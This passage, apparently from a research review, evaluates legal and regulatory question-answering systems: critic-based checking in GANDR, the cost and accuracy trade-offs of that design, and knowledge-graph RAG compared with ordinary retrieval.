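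However, the critic did not produce GANDR's high score. A simple program checks the format of the first draft, and if the format is right, the system returns that draft whatever the critic finds. The system returned the first draft in 98.6% of 925 runs. In the other 13, it used all its rewrites and none passed. GANDR's first draft uses the same instructions as the self-check system, minus a six-line checklist, so most of the 11.3-point lead seems to come from removing the checklist.

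When Qian and colleagues required 95% of claims to pass the critic's check, nearly every draft went back for rewriting and strict accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. The share of correct conclusions fell by the same 22.7 points, so the rewriting damaged more than the citations. Masimov and colleagues had a similar problem in their cardiology test, where the checker wrongly refuted some claims and rewriting them introduced new errors.

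The critic may still be useful for directing a lawyer's attention. On 131 claims whose labels two law-trained annotators agreed on, 80% of its flags were right and it caught 88% of the poorly supported claims. The 88% is probably too high for normal use, because the researchers chose equal numbers of claims for each of the critic's four verdicts, three of which count as flags. The published rates imply that 11 of the 35 claims it passed were poorly supported. If it passed 80 of every 100 claims, and the error rates among passed and flagged claims stayed the same, it would catch only about 40% of the poorly supported ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on just 35 claims.

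Claims that a document lacks something are particularly hard to check because no single clause can prove them. In one example, the draft answers that a contract does not deal with ownership of intellectual property and cites a clause on revenue sharing. The critic flags the clause as irrelevant, though the answer may well be right. The critic also has nothing to check when the draft leaves out a condition, and the study did not measure omissions.

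With GPT-5.4, the system with the critic reached 80.0% strict accuracy and cost about $10.30 to run on all 185 items, while the one with the self-check list reached 76.8% and cost about $3.10. A user who wanted only the accuracy could run GANDR's drafter alone for about the same cost as the self-check system, but would lose the claim-by-claim report and the warning on answers that never pass the format check.

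### Knowledge graphs and ordinary RAG

A knowledge graph stores rules, definitions and other items as points joined by labelled links, such as "defined in" or "supersedes". Software can follow these links to text whose wording does not resemble the question. *Let's have a chat with the EU AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a request for the eight areas listed in "the annex referenced in the definition of high-risk AI systems". To answer it, a system has to find the definition and then follow its reference to the annex. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes how ordinary search of US federal regulations can return a section without the definitions that govern it.

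*LegalGraphRAG* (2026) reports that its system outperformed ordinary RAG on a collection of Chinese criminal cases by 18.7 percentage points with a model of about 8 billion parameters and by 12.1 points with one of about 200 billion. The system also divides the work among several agents, so the graph may not account for all of the improvement.

Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, tested five models on 42 questions about AI policy documents. Knowledge graphs raised the judge's scores by 0.17 to 0.55 on a five-point scale, compared with giving the models no documents. With the graphs, the models also received the original source passages, so ordinary RAG might have helped as much.

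Graphs can also introduce omissions. In Baldwin and Ghanavati's system, one entry sometimes summarised several categories from an annex of the EU AI Act, and the models then reproduced only part of the list. *A2RAG* (2026) calls such losses "extraction loss". A graph records which things are related but often drops the conditions, thresholds, dates and exceptions. For example, it might link section 12 to the market fee but omit the alcohol exception.

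*RegDivergence-101* (2026) gives an example from US and European medicines rules. The US regulator specifies 15 years, while the European one decides case by case. The graph listed both rules as "recommended" and in agreement, but Claude Haiku detected the conflict when given the full text. F1 was 0.17 lower with the graph than with the full text, although the sample was small and the margins of error overlap. Using the graph only to find passages, then giving the model the original text of those passages, should avoid much of this loss.

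Following links also takes more tokens and time. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), which concerns company filings, not rules, gave each system 60 attempts. Ordinary RAG refused 39 times and graph search once, but graph search used 4.4 times as many tokens and took 4.6 seconds per attempt instead of 1.3. Ordinary RAG succeeded on at most nine attempts, though it made no false statements. Graph search had the highest cost per successful answer, which implies that it succeeded on at most 39 attempts, although it refused only once.

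Graph-based and ordinary RAG also succeed on different questions. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B on general text, 13.6% of the questions got a correct answer only from graph-based RAG, and another 11.6% only from ordinary RAG. If a system could predict which method would work better for each question, it could therefore answer more questions correctly than either method alone.
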